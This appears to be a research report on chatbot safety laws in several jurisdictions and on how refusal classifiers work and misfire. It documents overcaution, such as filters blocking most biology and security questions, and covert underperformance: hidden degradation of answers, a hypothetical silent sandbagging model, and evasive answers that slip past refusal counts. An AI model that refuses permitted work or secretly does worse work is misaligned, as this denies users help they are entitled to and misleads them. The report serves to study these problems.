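New York's governor signed a law on chatbots and children on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes it "unlawful for an operator to provide unsafe AI companion features" unless the operator has established that the user is not a minor. An operator is any person or company that provides the chatbot. The definition of a companion covers any generative system that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants as well as chatbots sold as friends. Workplace tools are exempt, as are customer service bots and research aids that cannot respond on other topics.

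The law lists 12 unsafe features. Some concern content, such as sexually explicit material or text that promotes or facilitates suicide, disordered eating or drug abuse. Others concern how the chatbot behaves. It may not suggest that it is human, flatter the user, present personal opinions or encourage a child to keep conversations secret. It also may not use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before.

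The law does not mention filters, and a filter would help with only part of the list. It could catch an explicit passage. To stop flattery, the operator would probably have to change how the model writes, and enforcing the 12-hour limit would require changing what information the model receives.

An operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to check the user's age and does not know the user to be a minor. Adults who decline the age check must therefore get the restricted version too. For example, the chatbot must refuse to help a 34-year-old novelist with an explicit scene if the novelist's age hasn't been verified. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a business lobby, warned that an earlier draft of the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them.

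The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by message, child or feature. A feature is unsafe if it generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, and the law gives operators no express defence for having taken reasonable care.

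Refusing too much is not a violation, so the law adds no penalty to what an operator loses from a needless refusal. To use invented figures, suppose an operator estimates that each prohibited answer has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $25,000 penalty, an expected cost of $2.50, and that a needless refusal costs five cents in lost goodwill. Refusing is then cheaper whenever the answer has more than about a 2% chance of being prohibited.

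Vague wording leaves the legality of more answers in doubt. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, New York's law bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a girl writes that she has failed an exam and the chatbot asks whether she is all right, it is unclear whether the operator has broken the law.

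### The EU ban on sexual images

A much narrower ban took effect in the EU on 2 December 2026. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the part on intimate images as prohibiting anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates them.

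The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits when this applies to a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A provider breaks the law if it intends the system to make such material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse. As under the NetzDG, the penalty depends on a fault in the company's system, so a provider is not liable merely because one user once obtained a nude picture of a neighbour.

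The regulation's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, list measures a provider could take, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and responding to reports of abuse. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider could in principle comply without a filter, for example by training an image model without nude pictures. But if most competitors use filters, a provider without one may find it hard to argue that its safeguards are state of the art.

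A "deployer", someone who uses an AI system for non-private purposes, is liable only for using it in order to make the prohibited material. In *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies to review their usage policies and technical safeguards. Breaches of the AI Act's bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

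The regulation protects lawful expression by limiting what a provider has to prevent, but it sets no penalty for blocking lawful images. The ban excludes cartoons, nudes that do not depict an identifiable person, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing intimate photograph. Lawmakers relied on these limits to justify the interference with freedom of expression, but an image generator that refused all nudity, including a figure for a life-drawing class, would still comply.

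Consent is especially hard for filters to judge, because two requests for an intimate picture of the same person may look identical even if that person agreed to only one. Companies whose tools are meant for intimate images must provide a way to collect and prove consent. Refusing both requests is simpler for a general image generator.

The ban on child abuse material exempts activity that national law treats as legitimate, and the recitals mention "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system produce prohibited output. Without such an exemption, a provider could break the law by checking whether its safeguards work.

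### California's protocols and audits

California's SB 243 regulates an operator's precautions more than a chatbot's individual answers. The Legislature passed it in 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has "a protocol for preventing the production" of content about suicide, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

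These duties cover adults as well as children. Refusing to discuss suicide would not satisfy them, because a suicidal user must also receive the referral. The law does not require a filter, but an operator needs some way to recognise suicidal messages, and a classifier is an obvious choice.

According to *SB 1119*, a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

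The governor signed California's second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures to prevent the companion chatbot from" doing any of 14 things. Several of these, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human and giving excessive praise, resemble items on New York's list. But an operator whose chatbot gives a prohibited answer can defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable.

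Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, then take measures that reasonably reduce them and document those measures. The operator must also undergo an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The auditor must report how the operator tested its safeguards, but the law does not require anyone to measure false refusals.

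One clause does address the danger of refusing too much. Under it, the list of prohibited behaviour does not prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The clause protects operators whose chatbots answer such questions, but it gives children no right to an answer if a chatbot refuses.

The California and New York laws also treat a chatbot's memory differently. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday and asks about doses of a painkiller on Wednesday. California requires operators to switch off memory between conversations by default, but exempts information needed for the child's safety, so the chatbot may use Monday's message. New York's ban on using health information from earlier sessions has no such exception, so the chatbot may have to respond to Wednesday's question without using Monday's message.

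Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could cost $1 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an operator can avoid most of these duties by excluding children, and then only has to check ages and publish how it does so. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it defines a companion by what the system can do, not by how the company markets it.

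### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". These are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet this duty.

The code's list of possible safeguards includes filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

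The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models. One dangerous answer would not normally prove such a breach, and no rule sets a maximum rate of false refusals. The original Act would have let the Commission make a code generally valid across the EU. The EU removed that power in July 2026, and the Commission must now publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

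### China's targets for refusals and answers

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, covers false refusals as well as dangerous answers. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026), services must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and "all other questions shall be answered".

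To test this, the provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, covering 17 risks that include terrorism, discrimination, subverting state power and harming the national image. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. Testers then draw at least 300 questions from each bank.

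| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the bank | 500 | 500 |
| Minimum sample | 300 | 300 |
| Required refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |
| Refusals in a sample of 300 | At least 285 | At most 15 |

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics might pass the first test, but it would fail the second. The provider therefore has a reason to distinguish between sensitive questions instead of blocking the whole subject. However, the government decides which political questions belong in which bank, so a refusal to help criticise the state can count as correct even if the criticism would be lawful in Germany.

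The test is also a poor guide to how often refusals are wrong in everyday use. Suppose users ask a million questions, and the model should refuse 1,000 of them. A model that barely met both targets would refuse 950 of those and 49,950 others, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The share would probably be lower in practice, because the second bank concentrates on sensitive subjects and most users ask about easier ones. To find the actual share, a regulator would have to test a random sample of real requests.

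The standard comes closer to compulsory filtering than the American or EU rules do. Providers must use keywords, classifiers and other means to detect illegal or unhealthy input, and must suspend service to users who enter it repeatedly. A reference appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. In a separate test, at least 90% of the model's output must be free of 31 listed risks.

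The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, which is not binding in itself. The refusal percentages appear only in the reference appendix. China's Interim Measures of 2023 are the binding regulation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document for those measures.

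The standard still matters because providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must file their services with the authorities, and officials can use the standard when they do. A provider that misses the 95% target risks trouble with its filing, but the standard sets no fine. CSET doubts how far the stricter requirements can be enforced because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

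### Platform laws in Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom and Australia have applied laws written for online platforms to generative AI. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to take proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering priority illegal content by means of the service". If a user makes an illegal image with a chatbot and posts it on a social network, the network has the same duties as it has for any other post. The Act also covers chatbots that search the web.

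A chatbot that only talks to one user and does not search the web fell outside these duties. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers comply with the rules on illegal content.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing in its duties under the Online Safety Act. The Act does not require a filter in every case, though Ofcom's codes recommend hash matching against known child abuse images for some services. Companies must have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, and users can complain if a platform removes their posts. That complaint process does not help someone whose chatbot has refused to answer, because the platform has removed nothing.

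Australia relies on industry codes and standards that its eSafety Commissioner enforces. A standard in force since December 2024 requires providers of high-risk generative services to reduce the risk that people use them to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material. Since March 2026 further codes have required providers of companion chatbots to keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm away from children, partly through age checks. Companies can face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The rules allow different safeguards and set no limit on false refusals.

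### The Munich judgment on song lyrics

A court can restrict a model's outputs without a law on AI. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the regional court in Munich largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by wrongly attributing altered lyrics.

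In GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court reasoned that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible" (Piracy Monitor, *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). Users had entered simple prompts, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, also reads the judgment as making operators liable when simple prompts produce full lyrics. Under this reasoning, a model's operator does not get the protection that usually lets platforms hosting users' posts wait for a complaint before acting.

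An output filter could keep the nine lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but it might not be enough. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court found infringement in the model as well as in its outputs. It considered the lyrics to be memorised in the model, and a filter would not remove them. To resolve that part of the dispute, OpenAI would need a licence or a model that no longer contained the lyrics.

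Under German civil procedure, a company that culpably breaches an injunction can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment gives OpenAI no corresponding reason to avoid false refusals. If a filter blocked a critic's lawful quotation of two lines, the judgment would not help the critic.

The Munich court's judgment was not final, although GEMA's *Europe's first landmark ruling on AI* presents it as a clear verdict against the way OpenAI runs ChatGPT. The European Audiovisual Observatory thought an appeal very likely, but no appeal ruling is known. The EU's Court of Justice may also settle some of the legal questions in C-250/25, a separate case from Hungary to which the Munich court referred.

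### Pending bills and a comparison

More American rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One, Michigan's SB 760, has passed one chamber. It would require age checks and prohibit certain content for minors, and the attorney general and private individuals could enforce it.

The table compares the adopted rules with the NetzDG. "Likely" in the last column means a company could comply in another way but would probably use a filter.

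| Rule | Who is liable | What triggers a penalty | Do false refusals count? | Is a filter required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG, Germany (2017–2024) | Large social networks | Systemic failure in handling complaints, or faulty reporting | No separate penalty for deleting lawful posts | No |
| New York chatbot law (from January 2027) | Chatbot operators | Providing a listed feature to a minor or to a user of unchecked age | No | No, but likely for some features |
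| EU ban on sexual images | Providers; deployers who make the material on purpose | Intended use, or inadequate safeguards against foreseeable and reproducible outputs | No, but the ban is narrow | No, but likely |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Having no adequate protocol on suicide and self-harm | No, but a referral is compulsory | No, but likely |
| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Operators, mainly those that admit children | Negligent or intentional breach, such as lacking reasonable safeguards | No, but answers about abuse are expressly allowed | No, but likely |
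| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models | Breach of the Act's duties; the code is voluntary | No | No; the code lists filters as one option |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Service providers | No fine of its own; failure may obstruct filing | Yes, at most 5% in the reference test | Yes for inputs, as part of a recommended standard |
| UK Online Safety Act | Providers of covered services | Failure to take proportionate measures | No limit, but a duty to consider free expression | Not generally |
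| Australian codes and standards | Providers of covered services | Failure to follow the applicable code or standard | No | No, but likely |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* (not final when issued) | OpenAI | Culpable breach of the injunction | No | No, and a filter may not be enough |

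## How refusals and output filters work and how often they err

Leading chatbots now rarely refuse harmless everyday questions, but in 2026 the filters around some of them blocked many legitimate requests about biology and computer security. Published refusal rates range from below 0.1% to nearly 100%, largely because they cover different parts of the system and different kinds of request.

### The path of a request

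If a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure, a filter against biological and chemical weapons may react simply because the question is about toxins. Research on this same question led to captopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses captopril in its post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to illustrate how hard it is to separate harmful requests from useful ones.

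*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system for Claude with one classifier before the model and one after it. The input classifier scores the user's question and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the question goes to the model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model answers, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word). It stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds its own threshold, so the user may get only part of it. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

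The classifiers learned from examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited subjects. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this design with two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal calculations, screens every exchange. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already made the calculations. If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, a larger classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

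final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks anything above 0. The probe gives the student's exchange a score of 2, and the larger classifier gives it −3. The final score is −0.25, so the answer continues. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without the student noticing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar cascades of cheap and expensive classifiers. The larger classifier does part of the job of a human reviewer on a social network, but it runs while the user waits.

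Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word would not end an answer. A passing mention of a poison therefore counts for less than a paragraph of instructions.

A blocked request can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. On most interfaces, Claude Fable 5.1 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A false positive therefore does less harm to the company, which can then set a lower threshold for blocking.

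Some checks happen after the model answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested one such check, in which Claude assessed its own conversations and gave each a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% does not account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. At a 1% rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, but none would interrupt an answer.

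| Layer | Where the threshold sits | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | A score for the request | The model does not answer |
| Trained refusal | No number; training and standing instructions move it | The model declines or answers only in part |
| Output classifier | A score for the answer so far | The answer stops |
| Two-stage filter | One score for a closer check, another for blocking | A block or a switch to a weaker model |
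| Self-assessment | A priority score | A human may review the conversation |

Standing instructions can move the threshold at which a model has been trained to refuse. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 without such instructions responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its Claude.ai website, it responded safely to 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

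### How companies choose a threshold

Sharma and colleagues first limited how many false refusals the filters could add. The limits were 0.5 percentage points on longer chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Within these and similar limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks. A law that penalises only harmful answers gives a company a reason to decide first how many missed attacks it will accept instead.

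Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology queries because it thought misuse of such a capable model could be catastrophic. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Fable 5 then became unavailable because of US export controls, which followed a report of a way around its safeguards. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that the classifier might cause false positives. The stricter filter followed government pressure, but measuring how many legitimate requests it affected would require comparing block rates before and after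 the change.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version switched biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Developers had complained, and one company's founder said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. So the risk of losing customers gives a company some reason to avoid false refusals, even if no law does.

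Companies also set different limits for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model will help with code review and patching but refuse to produce working demonstrations of exploits. OpenAI planned less restrictive safeguards through a separate programme, Daybreak. The same request can come from an attacker or someone defending a network, so information about the user may help more than a better interpretation of the request.

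Whether a block is a mistake depends on whose rules apply. Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If its rules prohibit a type of vaccine research because someone could misuse it, blocking a legitimate vaccine researcher counts as a correct decision. A company's error figures can therefore leave out refusals of lawful and useful requests, just as a social network's error figures can leave out removals of lawful posts that broke its rules.

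### False refusals in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues tested a filter against chemical weapons on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the study. Another filter that the researchers built the same way from different rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate can therefore depend as much on what a filter prohibits as on how well developers build it.

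Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this "shadow deployment", the system scored real requests without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusal flags.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original 0.38%. But the paper defines the figure as a share of all queries, so it includes any harmful ones that the filter rightly flagged. The researchers also rebuilt the older design with a tighter limit on false positives. That version refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system's rate is only about a third lower. The new system improved more on other measures. It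 needed only 3.5% as much additional computing power as the rebuilt version, and testers found serious weaknesses less often.

The September 2026 system card reports how often several Claude models refused harmless requests when tested without the filters Anthropic uses in production. The requests covered 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages, not including German. Without standing instructions, the models refused between 0% (Fable 5.1) and 0.59% (Sonnet 5) of them. On Claude.ai, the rates ranged from 0.34% to 1.54%. These rates cover only trained refusals, so they exclude harmless requests that a filter would block, such as a student's question stopped by a biology classifier.

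### Much higher rates on specialist subjects

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in early data for the complete Fable 5 system, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. An overall rate like this can hide frequent switches for a small group of users. If 20 of 1,000 sessions belonged to biologists, and the filter interrupted all 20 and 10 others, only 3% of sessions would involve a switch, but biologists would be switched to the weaker model every time.

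According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results predate the August changes.

The first constitutional classifiers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Sharma and colleagues report that false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

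*BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for danger. The table shows how often each model declined to engage with a sequence at all.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A different threshold alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so Opus 4.8 is probably better at telling toxins from harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 made almost no false refusals but also approved every toxin, so a false-refusal rate is of little use without the share of harmful requests that the same system stops.

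Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of harmless protein sequences in this test and at most 1.54% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own test. Both figures can be right because few people ask chatbots to examine proteins.

### German and other languages

Many tests of false refusals follow XSTest and OR-Bench, which collect harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) used OR-Bench requests in German and French to test small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The researchers sent each request once alone and once with a prefix placing it in the context of a supreme court.

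The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 200 requests for each figure.

| Subject of the harmless request | German, no prefix | German, court prefix | French, no prefix | French, court prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13% | 54% | 15% | 40% |
| Sexual content | 6% | 59% | 9% | 56% |
| Harmful acts | 12% | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Unethical acts | 18% | 48% | 15% | 41% |
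| Illegal acts | 33% | 61% | 35% | 62% |

On average, the model refused about 16% of the German requests without the prefix and 52% with it. Courts have good reason to ask about violence and crime, but mentioning a court made the model less useful. Among the other models, Gemma 4 E4B refused 4% of the German requests about violence without the prefix and 8% with it, while Qwen 3 refused almost nothing in either case.

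These results show that an English test cannot replace a German one. For Apertus, another of the models, the prefix had a much weaker effect in German than in French, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the model had really answered in German. The figures do not show how often German users meet a false refusal, because OR-Bench deliberately collects requests likely to provoke one and Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026.

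*HealMed* (2026) examined 400 answers per language to medical questions from larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash) and found no outright refusals in German or English. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. With no refusals in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. The study counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so it would not have counted an evasive answer with one helpful sentence.

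Refusals can also interfere with moderation. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Some refused because the original posts were offensive. Refusals were much more common in Spanish than in Chinese, and post length did not explain them in any language tested, including German.

### Why most blocked requests can be acceptable

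Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not blocked | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 acceptable ones, so fewer than two in 100 blocks are correct. This precision is lower than in the earlier example of hate speech classifiers because harmful requests are even rarer here.

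The same filter would look excellent on a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable requests. It would block 950 harmful requests and five acceptable ones, so 99.5% of its blocks would be correct. The test in China's standard has the same limitation.

A balanced test is usually also too small to detect rare mistakes. In the example, at least half of the blocks would be correct only if the filter wrongly blocked no more than 95 acceptable requests, or about one in 10,500. If it made no mistakes on 1,000 acceptable test requests, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongful blocks per million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,500, the filter would have to handle more than 31,000 acceptable test requests without a mistake.

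A filter's measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests it is tested on. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested filters on harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones and harmless ones chosen to be difficult. One filter blocked harmful requests 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones but only 22 points more often than difficult harmless ones, so its false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult set. Another filter's rate differed by only 9 points between the two harmless sets. A company could make the first filter look good or bad by choosing which harmless requests to include in the test.

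State censorship of internet traffic has the same problem. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) points out that if the false-positive rate equals or exceeds the share of traffic the censor wants to stop, much of what the censor blocks will be acceptable. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 50 times the share of harmful requests.

Even so, blocking about 53 acceptable requests for each harmful one may be reasonable if the filter prevents help with a biological weapon, but not if it prevents a rude joke. A filter that blocked only 0.05% of all requests but still caught 95 harmful ones per million would wrongly block 405 per million, or about four for each harmful request.

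Determined users can sometimes get past filters. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model with filters refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. Human testers, who can adapt to each block, made about 198,000 attempts on the successor and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked for all eight dangerous questions in the test. Someone with a harmless question has less reason to keep trying, so a false refusal may stop that person more reliably than a correct refusal stops an attacker.

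### Political refusals in Chinese models

The Chinese state expects chatbots to refuse questions on political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models from several countries, in several languages, about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions.

The researchers distinguished error messages and stock replies, which suggest a separate filter, from refusals in the model's own words, which suggest training. This distinction helps show where in the system a refusal arose, but not whether the law or the company's own policy caused it. Models from the French company Mistral also wrote a noticeable number of refusals, although France has no comparable rules on political answers. In some of the refusals the study counted, the model said only that it did not know the person.

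*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) investigated the motive behind refusals by comparing political criticism with requests that could help people organise. Refusals partly followed the potential for collective action, which suggests a concern with protest as well as criticism, but models also refused some criticism with little such potential. The researchers then asked four Chinese models to label the requests instead of carrying them out. One refused some of this work. The other three labelled political criticism with little potential for organising as harmless in that respect 95.2% of the time, so models that refuse such criticism are probably not mistaking it for a call to protest.

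All four models come from companies subject to the same Chinese rules, so the law alone cannot explain why one refused to label requests that the others labelled. Company policy or differences in training must play a part. Behaviour the models share is easier to attribute to the law, but it may also come from training on similar censored text. A better test would compare a company's service in China with its version for other countries, or run an openly available model without the company's filters. If the refusals disappeared without the filters, they would come from the Chinese service rather than the model's training.

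Refusal counts also missed evasive answers, in which the models avoided the request without openly refusing it. These made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Asked to help draft a complaint about a local official, for example, a model might only recommend the official complaints office. If testers counted only open refusals, a provider could meet China's 5% limit by training its model to be evasive.

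### Worse answers without a refusal

Sometimes the user cannot tell that a safeguard has affected the answer. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote in the system card that the model would recognise requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry among researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. A user who is told about a switch to a weaker model may get an equally poor answer, but can look for help elsewhere.

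A model could also do worse work without its developer intending it. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 programming tasks when the instructions describe them as routine work, but only 60 when the instructions mention a sensitive subject, and its answers give no hint of the difference. Counting refusals would miss the gap, because the model refuses none of the tasks. Testers would have to grade the answers and compare the scores under the two sets of instructions.

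## Which German findings carry over to generative models

The NetzDG's incentives carry over to generative models better than its estimated effects do. If a law penalises only harmful answers, AI providers have the same reason to refuse doubtful requests that German networks had for deleting doubtful posts. But the NetzDG's estimated effect on hatred and violence depended on posts that thousands of people could read, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person.

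### Three readings of the German record

Free-expression groups treat the NetzDG as a warning. Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, infers from his organisation's three-country study that platforms are too cautious, possibly because of the fines. He admits that the study could not show who deleted the comments, but notes that Meta found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024 before any user reported it. That figure doesn't establish who deleted the comments in the study, because it covers only posts that Meta treated as hate speech, and most of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions.

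The warning is more convincing without that study. The best German evidence for it is YouTube's statement that the company acted promptly even in doubtful cases to avoid fines. Experience with other laws also supports the warning. In *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), Keller, a legal scholar and former Google lawyer, told the US Senate that when complaints can make a platform liable, its safest and cheapest course is to grant them all. American copyright law allows appeals, provides for the return of lawful uploads and penalises complaints made in bad faith. Even so, she says, improper complaints are extremely common and far too often succeed.

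Another of her examples partly supports the opposite conclusion. Google reported that nearly half of the requests to remove 7.8 million web pages from its search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten" were legally invalid. Google evidently examined the requests to determine this, though a smaller company might not be able to afford such a review.

Some free-expression advocates have applied the warning to AI. Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, argues that the AI Act's duty to mitigate "systemic risks" encourages companies to suppress controversial speech, because they cannot know what counts as a negative effect on society as a whole. His evidence from a similar duty in the DSA consists of threats and letters from the EU commissioner then in charge, not counts of removed posts. He does not take the argument this far, but if he is right,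 a compulsory filter could do more damage than the NetzDG, because it would apply the same caution to every request instead of only to reported posts.

The economists who studied the law see evidence that penalties reduce harm. Jiménez Durán and colleagues credit the law with milder tweets about refugees and fewer attacks on them. Schwarz and Jiménez Durán argue that effective moderation can reduce such harm without damaging public debate.

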